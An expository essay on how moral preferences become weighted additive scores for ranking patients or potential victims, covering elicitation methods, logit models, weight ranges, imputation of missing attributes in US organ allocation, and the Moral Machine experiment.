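# Scoring whose life to save: how moral preferences become weighted numerical scores, and where the scores fail

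## How a weighted score for saving lives is built

A weighted score for saving lives is a number used to rank people who need rescue or treatment when there is not enough for everyone. The scorer compares them on several attributes, such as age or expected survival, gives more weight to the attributes that matter more, and adds up the results. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ, and that the American system for lungs already ranks its candidates by a sum of this kind. Researchers also build such scores from surveys. They ask volunteers which of two people in danger to save, repeat the question with other pairs, and look for the numbers that best reproduce the answers.

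The method comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options that differ in several ways. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 British government manual, credits Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa with the first complete exposition, in a 1976 book. Analysts have since used the method to evaluate nuclear waste sites and road schemes, and the manual illustrates it with a family choosing a toaster. Applying it to lives does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that a respondent may care about a patient's past misbehaviour, and that a score can include this as easily as years of life gained.

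### The formula and two patients

A scorer begins by choosing the attributes and dividing each into categories. Age might have the categories child, adult and elder. A profile is one complete description of a person, with a category for every attribute. Each category then gets a value between 0 for the worst and 1 for the best, and each attribute gets an importance weight, with all the weights summing to 1. The last step is to multiply each value by its weight and add the products:

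S(x) = Σ w_i v_i(x_i)

Here x is the profile, x_i is its category on attribute i, v_i(x_i) is the value of that category, w_i is the weight of the attribute, and Σ denotes the sum over all attributes. Smith and Dyer (2021) set out this normalised additive form in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*. Scores range from 0, for the profile with the worst category on every attribute, to 1, for the profile with the best. Choice modellers call the product of weight and value a part-worth.

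Suppose a hospital committee chooses three attributes. Age has a weight of 0.5, and a child scores 1, an adult 0.6 and an elder 0. Dependants have a weight of 0.3, and a patient scores 1 with dependants and 0 without. Survival has a weight of 0.2, with good scored as 1 and poor as 0.

Patient A, an adult with dependants and poor survival prospects, scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. Patient B, a child with no dependants and good survival prospects, scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7, so B ranks first under the committee's numbers.

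The same few numbers rank every patient the committee could meet:

| | Dependants, good survival | Dependants, poor survival | No dependants, good survival | No dependants, poor survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Adult | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Elder | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

A child with nothing else in their favour, an adult with good survival prospects and no dependants, and an elder with both dependants and good survival prospects all score exactly 0.5. Any additive score allows strength on one attribute to compensate for weakness on another.

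The elder in the bottom right corner scores 0 because that option is the lowest of those compared, not because the life has no value. The Government Analysis Function warns against this misreading in its guide for British officials, *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024). The scores lie on an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, so only the differences between them are meaningful, not their ratios. A patient at 0.6 is therefore not worth two patients at 0.3.

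### Asking people for the numbers

The direct way to get the values and weights is to ask people for them. For category values, analysts usually have people rank the categories before rating them, because answers about order are much more repeatable than answers about strength. The worst category gets 0, the best gets 100 (or 1), and people place the rest in between. For a continuous attribute, such as years of life gained, the analyst can ask which number of years is halfway in value between the worst and the best. Further midpoints then fill in the curve relating years to value.

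Setting the weights takes more care, and the recommended technique is swing weighting. It starts from an imaginary patient in the worst category on every attribute, in this example an elderly person with no dependants and poor survival prospects. Committee members then choose the single change from worst to best that would most strengthen that patient's claim. If they choose age, the change in age gets 100 points. They score the other changes relative to it, perhaps giving 60 to dependants and 40 to survival. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

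*Multi-criteria analysis* describes how a group sets the weights. Participants write down their number for each swing without discussion and then reveal it. Those with extreme numbers explain their reasoning, and the group discusses them. A smaller subset, usually the decision maker or the most senior people present, then decides the final weight rather than averaging everyone's opinion.

Direct rating has a subtler problem, which Smith and Dyer illustrate with a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, on a scale up to 1, by the square root of its length in years. (Their example also includes consumption, which is held fixed here.) Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum that fits the person's choices. If an analyst asks for the quality level halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, but the midpoint in that sum is about 0.45. An analyst who writes down 0.6,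 gets the other values in the same way and adds them up will have the wrong model.

The error can change who is ranked first. Suppose the choice is between one year in perfect health and nine years at quality 0.4. The person values the first at 1 × √1 = 1 and the second at 0.4 × √9 = 1.2, and so prefers the nine years. The analyst scales quality from 0.2 to 1 and length from 0 to 50 years, adds the two with equal weights, and gets about 0.57 for the single year and 0.34 for the nine.

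Directly rated values therefore depend on the extra assumption that a step on one attribute feels equally large whatever the other attributes are. Smith and Dyer find that many applications make this assumption without stating it. Some theorists doubt that such judgements of size mean anything, since no choice ever reveals them. The economist Mark Machina wrote that he would answer such a question "by asking what it meant".

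### Inferring the numbers from choices

The other method asks respondents for choices, not sizes. In a pairwise comparison, the respondent sees two profiles and picks one. Keswani and colleagues reproduce an example from a kidney survey. Patient A works 10 hours a week, would gain 25 years of life, has three elderly dependants and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, would also gain 25 years, has no elderly dependants and has waited one year. A single answer reveals little about the weight of each attribute, because several differ at once. From answers to many pairs, researchers can estimate the weights that would produce the whole pattern of choices.

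People do not answer with perfect consistency, and they waver most when two profiles are close. The usual way to allow for this is a logit model, in which the probability of choosing an option rises along an S-shaped curve with its advantage in score:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k[S(B) − S(A)]))

The number e is about 2.718, and k measures how consistently the respondent follows the score. When two profiles tie, the respondent is equally likely to pick either one, whatever the value of k. In the committee's example, B leads A by 0.1. If k is 10, a respondent who shares the committee's values picks B about 73% of the time. With a lead of 0.5, that rises to 99%. If k is 2, the respondent picks B only 55% of the time when the lead is 0.1.

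The analyst fits the model by finding the part-worths that make the recorded answers most probable. Suppose these are 5 for child, 3 for adult and 0 for elder, 3 for having dependants, 2 for good survival, and 0 for the other two categories. The spans of the three attributes are then 5, 3 and 2, which sum to 10, the value of k. Dividing each span by 10 recovers the committee's weights, and dividing the adult's 3 by the child's 5 recovers the value of 0.6. The analyst cannot separate k from the overall size of the part-worths using the choices alone, and does so by the convention that weights sum to 1.

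Analysts often fit one such model to the answers of many people, which makes a figure of 73% ambiguous. Everyone may lean towards B but waver a little, or 73% of people may be sure of B and the other 27% equally sure of A. The formula fits both cases equally well. For a single respondent, Keswani and colleagues similarly distinguish noise in the answer, which grows when two options are close, from noise in the preference itself, as when a person weighs age heavily in one question and lightly in the next. The logit formula describes the noise in the answer.

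### Why a weight means nothing without its range

The committee gave survival a weight of 0.2. Suppose that "good" meant an 80% chance of living five years, "poor" meant a 20% chance, and each percentage point is worth the same. If the hospital then redefines "poor" as a 70% chance, the gap between worst and best shrinks from 60 points to 10, so the survival weight must shrink to a sixth, from 0.2 to about 0.033. Rescaling all three weights to sum to 1 makes them 0.6 for age, 0.36 for dependants and 0.04 for survival, although nobody has changed their mind about how much survival matters. An importance weight measures the value of moving from the worst category to the best, so it means very little unless those categories are reported with it.

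Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives an example in which ignoring this point leads to the wrong choice. A car buyer puts 0.7 of the weight on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars being compared cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer scores each attribute from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best and leaves the weights unchanged, the cheapest car wins with 7.0, against 4.1 and 3.0 for the others. (Monat prints 0.3 for the last, with the decimal point misplaced.) But the cheapest car is worst or tied for worst on everything except price, and the prices differ by at most $200. Adjusting the weights to the range of each attribute cuts the weight on price to about 0.18, and the most expensive car then wins easily.

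When people are asked for weights, they mostly make too little of this adjustment. Monat collects studies that measure it on an index where 1 is full adjustment and 0 is none. In two of them the average was 0.34. Another found 0.12 when people stated how important an attribute was, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people traded one attribute off against another. The psychologists Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron found no adjustment in five experiments out of six, and they speculated that people hold fixed "true" weights for moral reasons. If they are right, people asked "how important is age?" give a general conviction about age, and the analyst learns little about how much the gap between the particular ages on the form matters to them.

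Monat would let people keep their fixed weights and would set the ends of each scale to cover the whole range a person has in mind. This suits survival, which has natural ends at 0% and 100%. The ends are less clear for dependants, and somebody has to choose them. On the evidence Monat cites, swing weighting looks safer, even if it does not fully solve the problem. Inferring weights from choices accounts for range automatically, but the estimated weights apply only to the categories in the survey. If one survey finds that age counted for more than survival, a survey with a narrower spread of ages may find the opposite.

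How much an attribute varies cannot by itself determine its weight either. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose calculating weights for ethical attributes in military simulations from how much each attribute varies, with no human judgement during the run. For example, they say casualties should get less weight if they stay high in every scenario. This is reasonable for telling the scenarios apart, since an attribute on which all options are equal cannot decide between them, but it would be alarming as a statement about what matters. Akay and colleagues accept that their weights differ in kind from subjective importance, and they assume that a commander's judgement has already gone into the scales.

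Moving the zero point of an attribute's scale does not change how patients rank. Suppose the committee adds 1 to both survival values, so that good is 2 and poor is 1. Every patient's score rises by 0.2, which is the survival weight (0.2) times 1. A moves to 0.8 and B to 0.9, and the gap between them is still 0.1. The added 0.2 also cancels in the logit formula, which contains only the difference between two scores. These results assume that the scorer knows every patient's category on every attribute.

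### When a sum is legitimate

Adding is appealing largely because it requires few numbers. Ten attributes with three categories each make 59,049 possible profiles, but an additive score can rank them all with 20 part-worths, the points assigned to each category, once the worst category of each attribute is set to 0. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without some such structure, if all one knows is that more of each good thing is never worse, the information needed to find the best option can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. With a weighted sum, about 40 questions per participant were enough in their heart-transplant study. This efficiency is not evidence that people's preferences actually have the form of a sum.

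An additive score can reproduce a person's ranking of profiles only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the ranking of profiles that differ only on that group stays the same whatever categories they share on the remaining attributes. The attributes are mutually preferentially independent when this holds for every possible group. With three or more attributes, a theorem shows that this property also guarantees that such a score exists, given some technical conditions, chiefly that attributes vary finely enough for a small loss on one to offset a small gain on another. Smith and Dyer trace the theorem to Keeney and Raiffa's book and to the economist Gerard Debreu, who circulated his *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* in 1959. Where each attribute has only a few categories, as in most surveys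 about saving lives, independence is still necessary for an additive score but may not be sufficient.

Independence of preference is different from statistical independence. Older patients tend to have worse survival, but a person's views about age can still be independent of survival. *Multi-criteria analysis* illustrates dependence with a restaurant. Most diners choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but their preferred wine depends on the dish. According to the Government Analysis Function, a practical sign of dependence is that a respondent will not give a preference on one attribute because "it depends" on another.

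An interaction is a case in which the effect of one attribute depends on the category of another, and four profiles are enough to catch the kind that defeats a sum. Take two categories of age and two of survival, and keep everything else the same. A respondent thinks that, where survival is good, a child should come before an adult, who has already had a share of life. Where survival is poor, and treatment means weeks of suffering for a small chance, the same respondent would rather give the place to an adult, who can understand and accept those terms. In scores, this requires:

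S(child, good) > S(adult, good)

S(adult, poor) > S(child, poor)

If the two inequalities are added together, both sides have the same total, because in an additive score each side contains one part-worth each for child, adult, good and poor, plus whatever the patients have in common. The respondent's answers would require that total to be larger than itself, so no choice of weights or values can fit them, and more data will not help.

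The test also applies to combinations of attributes. In the committee's table, an adult with dependants scores 0.1 higher than a child without them, whether both have good or poor chances of survival. A respondent who favours the adult in one case and the child in the other has preferences that no sum of weights can represent, even if that person always prefers youth to age and dependants to none.

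Some interactions still allow a weighted sum to work. For the person who multiplied quality by the square root of length, the two interact because an extra year is worth more when quality is high. But this interaction never reverses a preference, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the scorer only wants a ranking, only reversals matter. Milder interactions can also distort the score when the scorer has already fixed the category values by direct rating, as the case of the single healthy year showed.

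A linear model fitted to someone's choices produces weights even if the importance of one attribute to that person depends on another, so the weights are not evidence that the person decided by weighing and adding. Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents whose decision rules did not fit the linear model used to learn them, including some who combined attributes in ways the model left out. When a respondent decided by a short series of yes-or-no questions, the procedure could at best find the closest linear rule, which still predicted choices relatively badly.

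When two attributes interact, the scorer can merge them into one, such as "age and prognosis", with a value for each combination. If a category is so bad that nothing should make up for it, a minimum requirement can remove those cases before the adding begins. For example, if "poor survival" in the committee's table meant that the patient would die with or without treatment, a child with dependants would still score 0.8 and come ahead of an adult without dependants whom treatment would save, at 0.5. Multiplying by survival instead of adding it would also prevent this, because a survival value of zero would make the whole score zero.

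### Over attributes, over people, over respondents

The score so far sums only the attributes of one person. Scores for saving lives often also sum over the people in a group and over the respondents who supplied the preferences. Each of these three sums needs its own justification, because an argument for one gives little support to the others.

When a choice would save different numbers of people, as when a lifeboat can reach either of two wrecks, their scores can be added only if zero stands for something definite, such as nobody being saved. A scale made only for ranking individuals leaves the meaning of zero open, and preferential independence among a person's attributes does not settle it. Suppose two elders with a good chance of survival and no dependants score 0.2 each, and one adult with dependants and a poor chance of survival scores 0.6. The adult wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding 1 to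 every age value raises each person's score by 0.5 and, as shown above, leaves the ranking of individuals unchanged. But the elders now win by 1.4 to 1.1, because the increase is counted twice for the pair and only once for the adult.

When respondents' scores are added together, the scale of each person's weights determines how much influence that person has. Suppose a second committee member agrees with the category values but puts 0.2 on age, 0.5 on dependants and 0.3 on survival. This member gives patient A 0.62 and patient B 0.5. The original weights favoured B by 0.1 and the new ones favour A by 0.12, so adding the two members' scores puts A ahead by 0.02. That result depends on both sets of weights summing to 1. If an analyst instead adds the raw part-worths from two logit models, with k at 10 for the first member and 8 for the second, the first member's scores favour B by 1.0 and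 the second's favour A by 0.96. The total now puts B ahead because the first member answered more steadily. Rescaling one person's weights doesn't change that person's own ranking, as Zilberstein and colleagues note of linear scores in general, but it can change the combined ranking.

*Multi-criteria analysis* treats whose preferences to include as ultimately a political choice. Where a group cannot agree on weights, the manual suggests carrying forward two or more sets side by side, since people who disagree about weights sometimes agree about the options. For example, the two committee members disagree about A and B, but both would rank an adult with dependants and a good chance of survival above either.

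## What a score does when an attribute is unknown or does not apply

People who rank patients often have incomplete information. A test result may have expired, or a donor may have died with no relative available who knows their medical history. In these cases the attribute is unknown, meaning that the person has a true category but the scorer does not know it. An attribute can also be inapplicable, meaning that there is no true category. A dog, for example, has no occupation. Both kinds of gap look the same on a form, and a computer must assign a number to either one to calculate a score.

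### Filling the gap for patient B

The committee gave weights of 0.5 to age, 0.3 to dependants and 0.2 to survival. Patient A, an adult with dependants and poor survival prospects, scored 0.6. Patient B, a child with no dependants and good survival prospects, scored 0.7. Suppose now that B's survival result has not arrived. B has 0.5 from age and nothing from dependants, and the last 0.2 is open. The committee's answer depends on how it fills the gap:

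| Rule for B's survival | Calculation | B's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter zero | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.50 | A |
| Enter the worst category, "poor" | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.50 | A |
| Enter the average, if 70% of patients have good survival | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.64 | B |
| Drop survival for B and rescale the other weights | 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.625 | B |
| Enter a "normal" value, here "good" | 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.70 | B |

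The committee could also wait for the result. Waiting makes sense here because B would rank above A if survival is good (0.7) and below A if it is poor (0.5). If A scored 0.75, waiting would be pointless because A would rank first whatever the result. If the committee can't wait, it may not need a precise estimate. B's expected score is higher than A's whenever B's chance of good survival is above 50%, so B ranks first whether the true figure is 60% or 80%.

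If the committee rescales B's score, it is in effect guessing B's medical prospects from B's age and lack of dependants. Dividing 0.5 by 0.8 gives 0.625, which is also the score B would get if the committee entered 0.625 for survival, because 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.625. Rescaling therefore isn't as neutral as it looks, although it seems to judge B only on what the committee knows. When the survival result is missing, the same rule gives a child with dependants a score of 1, as if the result had been good, and an elder without dependants a score of 0, as if it had been poor, with no medical reason for either guess.

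The committee could instead drop survival for both patients. A then scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and B still scores 0.625, so A ranks first. This at least compares the two on the same attributes, but it ignores A's poor prospects, which lowered A's full score by 0.2.

Rescaling is a form of averaging, and people may do something similar in their heads. In an experiment published in 1965, the psychologist Norman Anderson asked students how much they would like a person described by a few adjectives. If people add up what they hear, two mildly favourable adjectives on top of two very favourable ones should raise the rating. The ratings went slightly down, as they would if the students were averaging. However, four very favourable adjectives earned a higher rating than two, which a plain average cannot explain. Anderson's solution was to include a starting impression in the average:

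R = (w₀s₀ + Σ w_i s_i) / (w₀ + Σ w_i)

Here s₀ is the impression a person starts with, w₀ is its weight, and s_i and w_i are the value and weight of each piece of information. Each further very favourable adjective reduces the neutral starting point's share of the weighted average, so the rating rises. If a committee member starts from 0.5 with a weight of 0.2, B without a survival result is narrowly ahead of A, with (0.1 + 0.5) / 1.0 = 0.6 against (0.1 + 0.6) / 1.2, or about 0.58.

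Most surveys about saving lives cannot show whether their respondents add or average. When every profile has a category for every attribute, the denominator of the averaging formula is the same for all of them, so adding and averaging predict the same ranking. Researchers would have to leave attributes out of some profiles to tell the two apart. Anderson's students were also judging how likeable someone was, which is a different task from deciding who gets a lung. And even if people do average when an attribute is missing, it doesn't follow that a hospital should.

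### What zero stands for

Entering zero for B's survival was the same as entering "poor" only because the values in the committee's table run from 0 for the worst category to 1 for the best. Choice modellers often define zero differently. In dummy coding, the analyst sets one category of each attribute to zero and measures the others from it. In effects coding, the part-worths of each attribute sum to zero, so zero is the midpoint of a two-category attribute. An analyst can also centre the part-worths on the people being ranked, so that zero stands for the average patient.

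The table uses the part-worths that reproduced the committee's numbers: 5 for a child, 3 for an adult, 3 for having dependants and 2 for good survival. It recodes only survival, in each of these ways, because recoding the other attributes would change the scores of A and B by the same amount.

| Coding of survival | Good | Poor | A's total | B's total with zero entered | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
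| Dummy | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | A |
| Effects | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Centred on patients, 70% of them good | 0.6 | −1.4 | 4.6 | 5 | B |

These codings are interchangeable when information is complete, because they differ only in where they put the zero. But if someone fills an empty field with a zero, the codings lead to different choices about whom to save. An analyst who picked a coding for convenience has then unintentionally determined that choice.

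Zero can even mean different things within one formula. The Kidney Donor Profile Index compares kidneys from deceased donors in the United States by the risk that the transplant will fail. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), whose policies bind American transplant hospitals, explains the calculation in *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI)* (2024). The formula adds up terms for eight donor characteristics and then raises e to the power of the total. The age term begins with 0.0092 × (age − 40), so zero means the donor was 40. The term for high blood pressure is 0.1106 for a donor with a history of it and zero for a donor without, so zero means the donor was in the healthier category.

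This index and the lung formulas below mainly predict medical outcomes. Their coefficients come from what happened to past patients, not from anyone's judgment about whose life matters more. But they use the same arithmetic as scores built from moral preferences, and they raise the same problem of what to enter when a field is empty.

### When an average is a fair guess

If any of the eight fields in OPTN's kidney calculation is empty, the computer produces no index, and nobody can run the match that offers the kidney to patients. Staff may answer "unknown" for two of the fields, history of high blood pressure and history of diabetes. The calculation then treats the donor as having the same chance of the condition as donors in general. In 2022, 35.81% of donors had a history of high blood pressure, so an unknown history adds that share times the condition's weight, or 0.3581 × 0.1106 = 0.0396.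 For diabetes, the share was 12.57% and the weight is 0.2577, so an unknown history adds 0.0324.

OPTN gives the example of a 52-year-old donor with a history of high blood pressure, whose kidneys have 1.28 times the median donor's risk of failure. The figure would be 1.15 if the donor had no such history, and 1.20 if the history were unknown. The figure for an unknown history is closer to 1.15 than to 1.28 because most donors do not have high blood pressure.

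This kind of averaging is easy to defend when the score is additive. B's expected score is the known part plus survival's expected value times its weight, and B's other attributes don't affect how much survival adds. If survival mattered more for children than for adults, the committee would need to know B's age to work out how much the average should add to the score. The kidney index has a mild version of this problem because its formula takes an average inside the sum and then raises e to the result. For the example donor, averaging the two possible risks directly gives 1.198 and the official method gives 1.196, a trivial difference that would grow with a larger coefficient.

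Even with an additive score, the committee must be willing to value a 70% chance of good survival exactly as much as a category that is known for certain and worth 0.7. A committee that dislikes taking chances with a scarce organ could reasonably refuse.

A harder problem is choosing which group's average to use. Suppose 70% of all patients have good survival prospects, but only 45% of children with B's disease do. Using the 45% figure, B's expected score is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.59, and A ranks first. The kidney index uses the proportion among all of the previous year's donors, so a 20-year-old whose history of high blood pressure is unknown gets the same 0.0396 as a 70-year-old whose history is unknown, although high blood pressure is much more common in older people. The proportion in the donor's age group would be a better guess.

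The American lung score takes its averages from a narrower group when the patient is under 12. According to an OPTN guide updated in May 2026, these children are not scored with the individual survival formulas. Each receives 17.5984 points for survival after a transplant, based on an estimated 1,361 days of life in the first five years. For urgency, the more urgent of two priority groups receives 1.8013 points and the other 0.4161. The estimate at least comes from other children, though a particular child's prospects may be much better or worse.

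Using an average also assumes that the reason for the gap is unrelated to the missing value. Statisticians call information "missing at random" when, among people who are alike on everything recorded, those with a gap have the same mix of true values as those without. Medical test results often violate this assumption. Suppose that survival results are missing for 10% of patients with good prospects and 40% of those with poor prospects, perhaps because the sickest cannot complete the test. Of 100 patients, 70 have good prospects, and 7 of them lack a result. Of the 30 with poor prospects, 12 lack one. So only 7 of the 19 patients without results, or 37%, have good prospects. B's expected score falls to 0.57, which is below A's.

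OPTN's *Update Data Collection for Lung Mortality Models* (2022) adds a form field for DLCO, a breathing test measurement of how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood, and a separate question, "Too sick to perform DLCO test?" A "yes" explains why the result is missing, which is probably quite useful to know. The lung score does not use the answer yet, but OPTN is collecting it for future versions of the survival models.

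When a measurement is missing for a large share of people, the designers of a score can leave it out for everyone. The kidney index leaves out biopsy results, largely because many donated kidneys are never biopsied. This avoids the lopsided comparison that rescaling created between A and B. But it also means that a bad biopsy does not lower a kidney's rating, even when the surgeon has the report.

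### When a gap is worth having

Filling gaps with an average gives some people a reason to withhold information. If the committee enters 0.7 for every missing survival value, a hospital that knows its patient's prospects are poor can add 0.14 to the patient's score by not sending the result. Hospitals whose patients have good prospects will send their results, so the missing values will belong mostly to patients with poor prospects, for whom 0.7 is far too high.

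If the committee notices this and lowers the average it uses, more hospitals will report. Suppose there are four equally common results, a 90%, 60%, 30% or 10% chance of survival. The overall average is 47.5%, so hospitals hide results of 30% and 10%. The hidden results average 20%, and once the committee uses that figure, hospitals do better to report a 30% and hide only a 10%. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with the committee treating any unreported result as the worst possible one.

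When a patient's value is missing, the rules for an older version of the American lung score (OPTN, 2015) usually substitute either a "normal" value, which a healthy person would probably have, or a "least beneficial" value, which gives the patient the lowest score. The current score keeps both kinds of substitute, except for a few characteristics, such as age and diagnosis, which the hospital has to supply.

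What counts as least beneficial depends on what the formula is predicting. The lung score gives equal weight to two predictions, how long the patient would live over the next year without a transplant and how long over the five years after one. A patient earns points for a short expected life without a transplant and for a long one after it. The substitutes in OPTN's 2022 notice therefore point in opposite directions:

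| If this is missing | For survival without a transplant, enter | For survival after a transplant, enter |
|---|---|---|
| Functional status | No assistance needed | Total assistance needed |
| Assisted ventilation | No mechanical ventilation | Continuous mechanical ventilation in hospital |
| Creatinine, a blood test of kidney function | 0.1 mg/dL | 1.6 mg/dL |
| Distance walked in six minutes | 4,000 feet | 200 feet |

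(According to OPTN's *Policies* (2025), revised rules for the walking test took effect in September 2024, so the two distances may have changed.)

The score thus treats a patient whose functional status is missing as fully independent in one half of the calculation and totally dependent in the other. These values contradict each other as estimates, but both lower the patient's score, which gives hospitals a reason to fill in the form. In the guide to the current score, needing no assistance adds −0.598 to the sum that determines the risk of dying on the waiting list. For a patient who does need help, an empty field therefore multiplies the predicted rate of death by about 0.55, making the patient look much less urgent than they are.

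The rule for expired information is even harsher. *Adult Lung Candidate Listing Registration*, the instructions for the form, requires hospitals to update a patient's weight every six months. When the weight expires, the calculation of survival on the waiting list uses a body mass index of 100. The example patient in OPTN's guide has an index of 25, so even a seven-month-old weight would give a better estimate than an index four times the real one. The only good argument for the substitute is that it makes hospitals weigh people on time, but it penalizes the patient if the clinic forgets.

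A worst-case rule also does nothing about optional tests, such as heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart to measure pressures. Under the 2015 rules, a transplant programme could decide how often to update the results. That alone would have let a programme run the test and report the results only if they helped. OPTN closed this gap by requiring any programme that performed the test during the six-month interval to report the results, though a programme could still choose not to test.

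The choice between an average and the worst value therefore depends a lot on who controls the information. Assuming the worst is reasonable when a hospital could easily supply a result and hasn't. But if a donor has died and nobody knows whether they had diabetes, a penalty can't prompt anyone to supply the answer, and it would only make a usable kidney look worse than it probably is.

### When there is nothing to find out

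Suppose that B's chance of survival turns out to be good, but the committee now has doubts about the dependants attribute. B correctly scored 0 on it, since a child supports nobody. But some members feel that B should not lose 0.3 for lacking something no child could have. They propose treating the attribute as inapplicable and using one of the rules for missing information. There is now a third patient, C, an adult with dependants and a good chance of survival, who scores 0.8.

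| Rule for B's dependants | B's score | Lead over A (0.6) | Against C (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter zero, which is also the worst value | 0.70 | 0.10 | Behind |
| Enter the average, if 40% of patients have dependants | 0.82 | 0.22 | Ahead |
| Drop the attribute and rescale: 0.7 / 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Ahead |

B stays ahead of A under every rule, but the lead is four times as large in the bottom row as in the top row, and the choice of rule decides whether B or C gets the organ. Filling in a "normal" value does not help, because having no dependants is normal for a child but may not be for an adult. More information would not help either, because nothing about B is unknown.

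The argument for averaging fails when an attribute doesn't apply. When B's survival was unknown, 70% was an estimate of how likely B was to have good prospects, and a test could later show whether B did. But B is a child, so no test could show that B belongs to the 40% of patients with dependants. The extra 0.12 that B receives is a judgement about how children should rank against parents, not an estimate about B, and the committee has let the proportion of parents on the waiting list determine it. If more parents joined the list next year, every child's score would rise.

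Rescaling would also give a child's medical prospects more weight than an adult's, although nobody proposed that. Dividing by 0.7 raises the effective weight of survival from 0.2 to about 0.29 for children, while it stays at 0.2 for adults.

Whether the dependants attribute applies to B, who is a child, depends on why the committee included it. If the reason is that other people will suffer when a parent dies, the attribute applies, and zero is the right entry because no one depends on B for support. If the committee wants to recognise people who have taken on the care of others, the attribute does not apply, and a zero looks unfair because a child has had no opportunity to do so. The committee cannot work out from the data or the arithmetic which reason it holds.

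If the committee decides that the attribute does not apply, it can make the attribute conditional, so that the form includes the question about dependants only when the patient is an adult or an elder. The simplest way is to merge age and dependants into one attribute with five categories. With the existing part-worths, an adult with dependants gets 0.6, an adult without them 0.3, an elder with dependants 0.3 and an elder without them 0. The committee then has to place the child among these four by direct comparison, for example by deciding whether a child should come before an adult with dependants when their survival prospects are the same. If the members think the two have equal claims, the child gets 0.6 and B's total becomes 0.8, level with C's.

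This takes slightly more work because, with the worst category fixed at zero, the merged attribute needs four numbers instead of the three that the separate attributes needed. But the child's position now comes from a preference that someone holds, and the committee can defend or change it. Conditional attributes also keep survey respondents from seeing profiles that make no sense, such as a six-year-old with two children to support.

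On the revised lung form, the question about insulin treatment for diabetes has three possible answers: treated with insulin, not treated with insulin, and not diabetic. The third is for patients to whom the question does not apply. OPTN also removed an older option, "dependency unknown", so staff now have to find out which answer is correct.

Many scores use a zero for any attribute that does not apply. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes the characters in imagined car accidents with a table of ones and zeros, so an animal gets the same zero for "doctor" as a person with some other job. The table also has an entry for being non-human, which reduces the problem because the weight on that entry can account for the difference.

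## The Moral Machine: weights for kinds of people

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail and it cannot spare everyone. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities launched it in June 2016 as a kind of online game. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Other researchers have since used these decisions to estimate weights for kinds of people, such as the old or doctors, and to combine the weights of more than a million visitors into one rule a car could follow.

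### Thirteen dilemmas

In each dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill one group of one to five characters, or swerve and kill another. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The twenty characters include a boy, an elderly woman, a male athlete, a large man, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a baby in a stroller, a dog and a cat. There is no uncertainty about who the characters are or whether those the car hits will die.

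A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six contrasts, twice each: people against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, fit against large, high status against low, and female against male. The other one mixes characters at random. The computer also varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing on green, on red or without a signal. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the random ones.

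Legality does not apply to passengers, because they are not crossing the road. To avoid inventing a legality value for them, Awad and colleagues compare legal with illegal crossing only where both groups are pedestrians, and compare passengers with pedestrians only where there is no signal.

### Why the reported effects are not weights

The main results are nine differences in probability. For each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculate how much more often visitors spare a group in one category than a group in the other, averaging over everything else that varies. The effect for age is 0.49. Because the age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors must have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The three largest effects are for sparing people over pets, more characters over fewer,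 and the young over the old. The preference for staying on course over swerving is only 0.06.

The effects depend on which dilemmas the designers chose to show, so we can't conclude that age matters eight times as much as whether the car swerves. Suppose the designers added an equal number of dilemmas in which both groups are the same age. Age would give visitors no reason to prefer either group, so they would spare each half the time. Averaged over the original and added dilemmas, the probability of sparing a young group would fall to 62.25%, and for an older group it would rise to 37.75%. The effect would drop from 0.49 to 0.245, although nobody had changed their mind about age.

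The designers added a few such dilemmas late in the project but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues expect that including them on equal terms would halve the effects of species, age, fitness, status and gender, leave the effect of number unchanged, and increase the effects of the other three attributes. This could change the ranking of the nine attributes.

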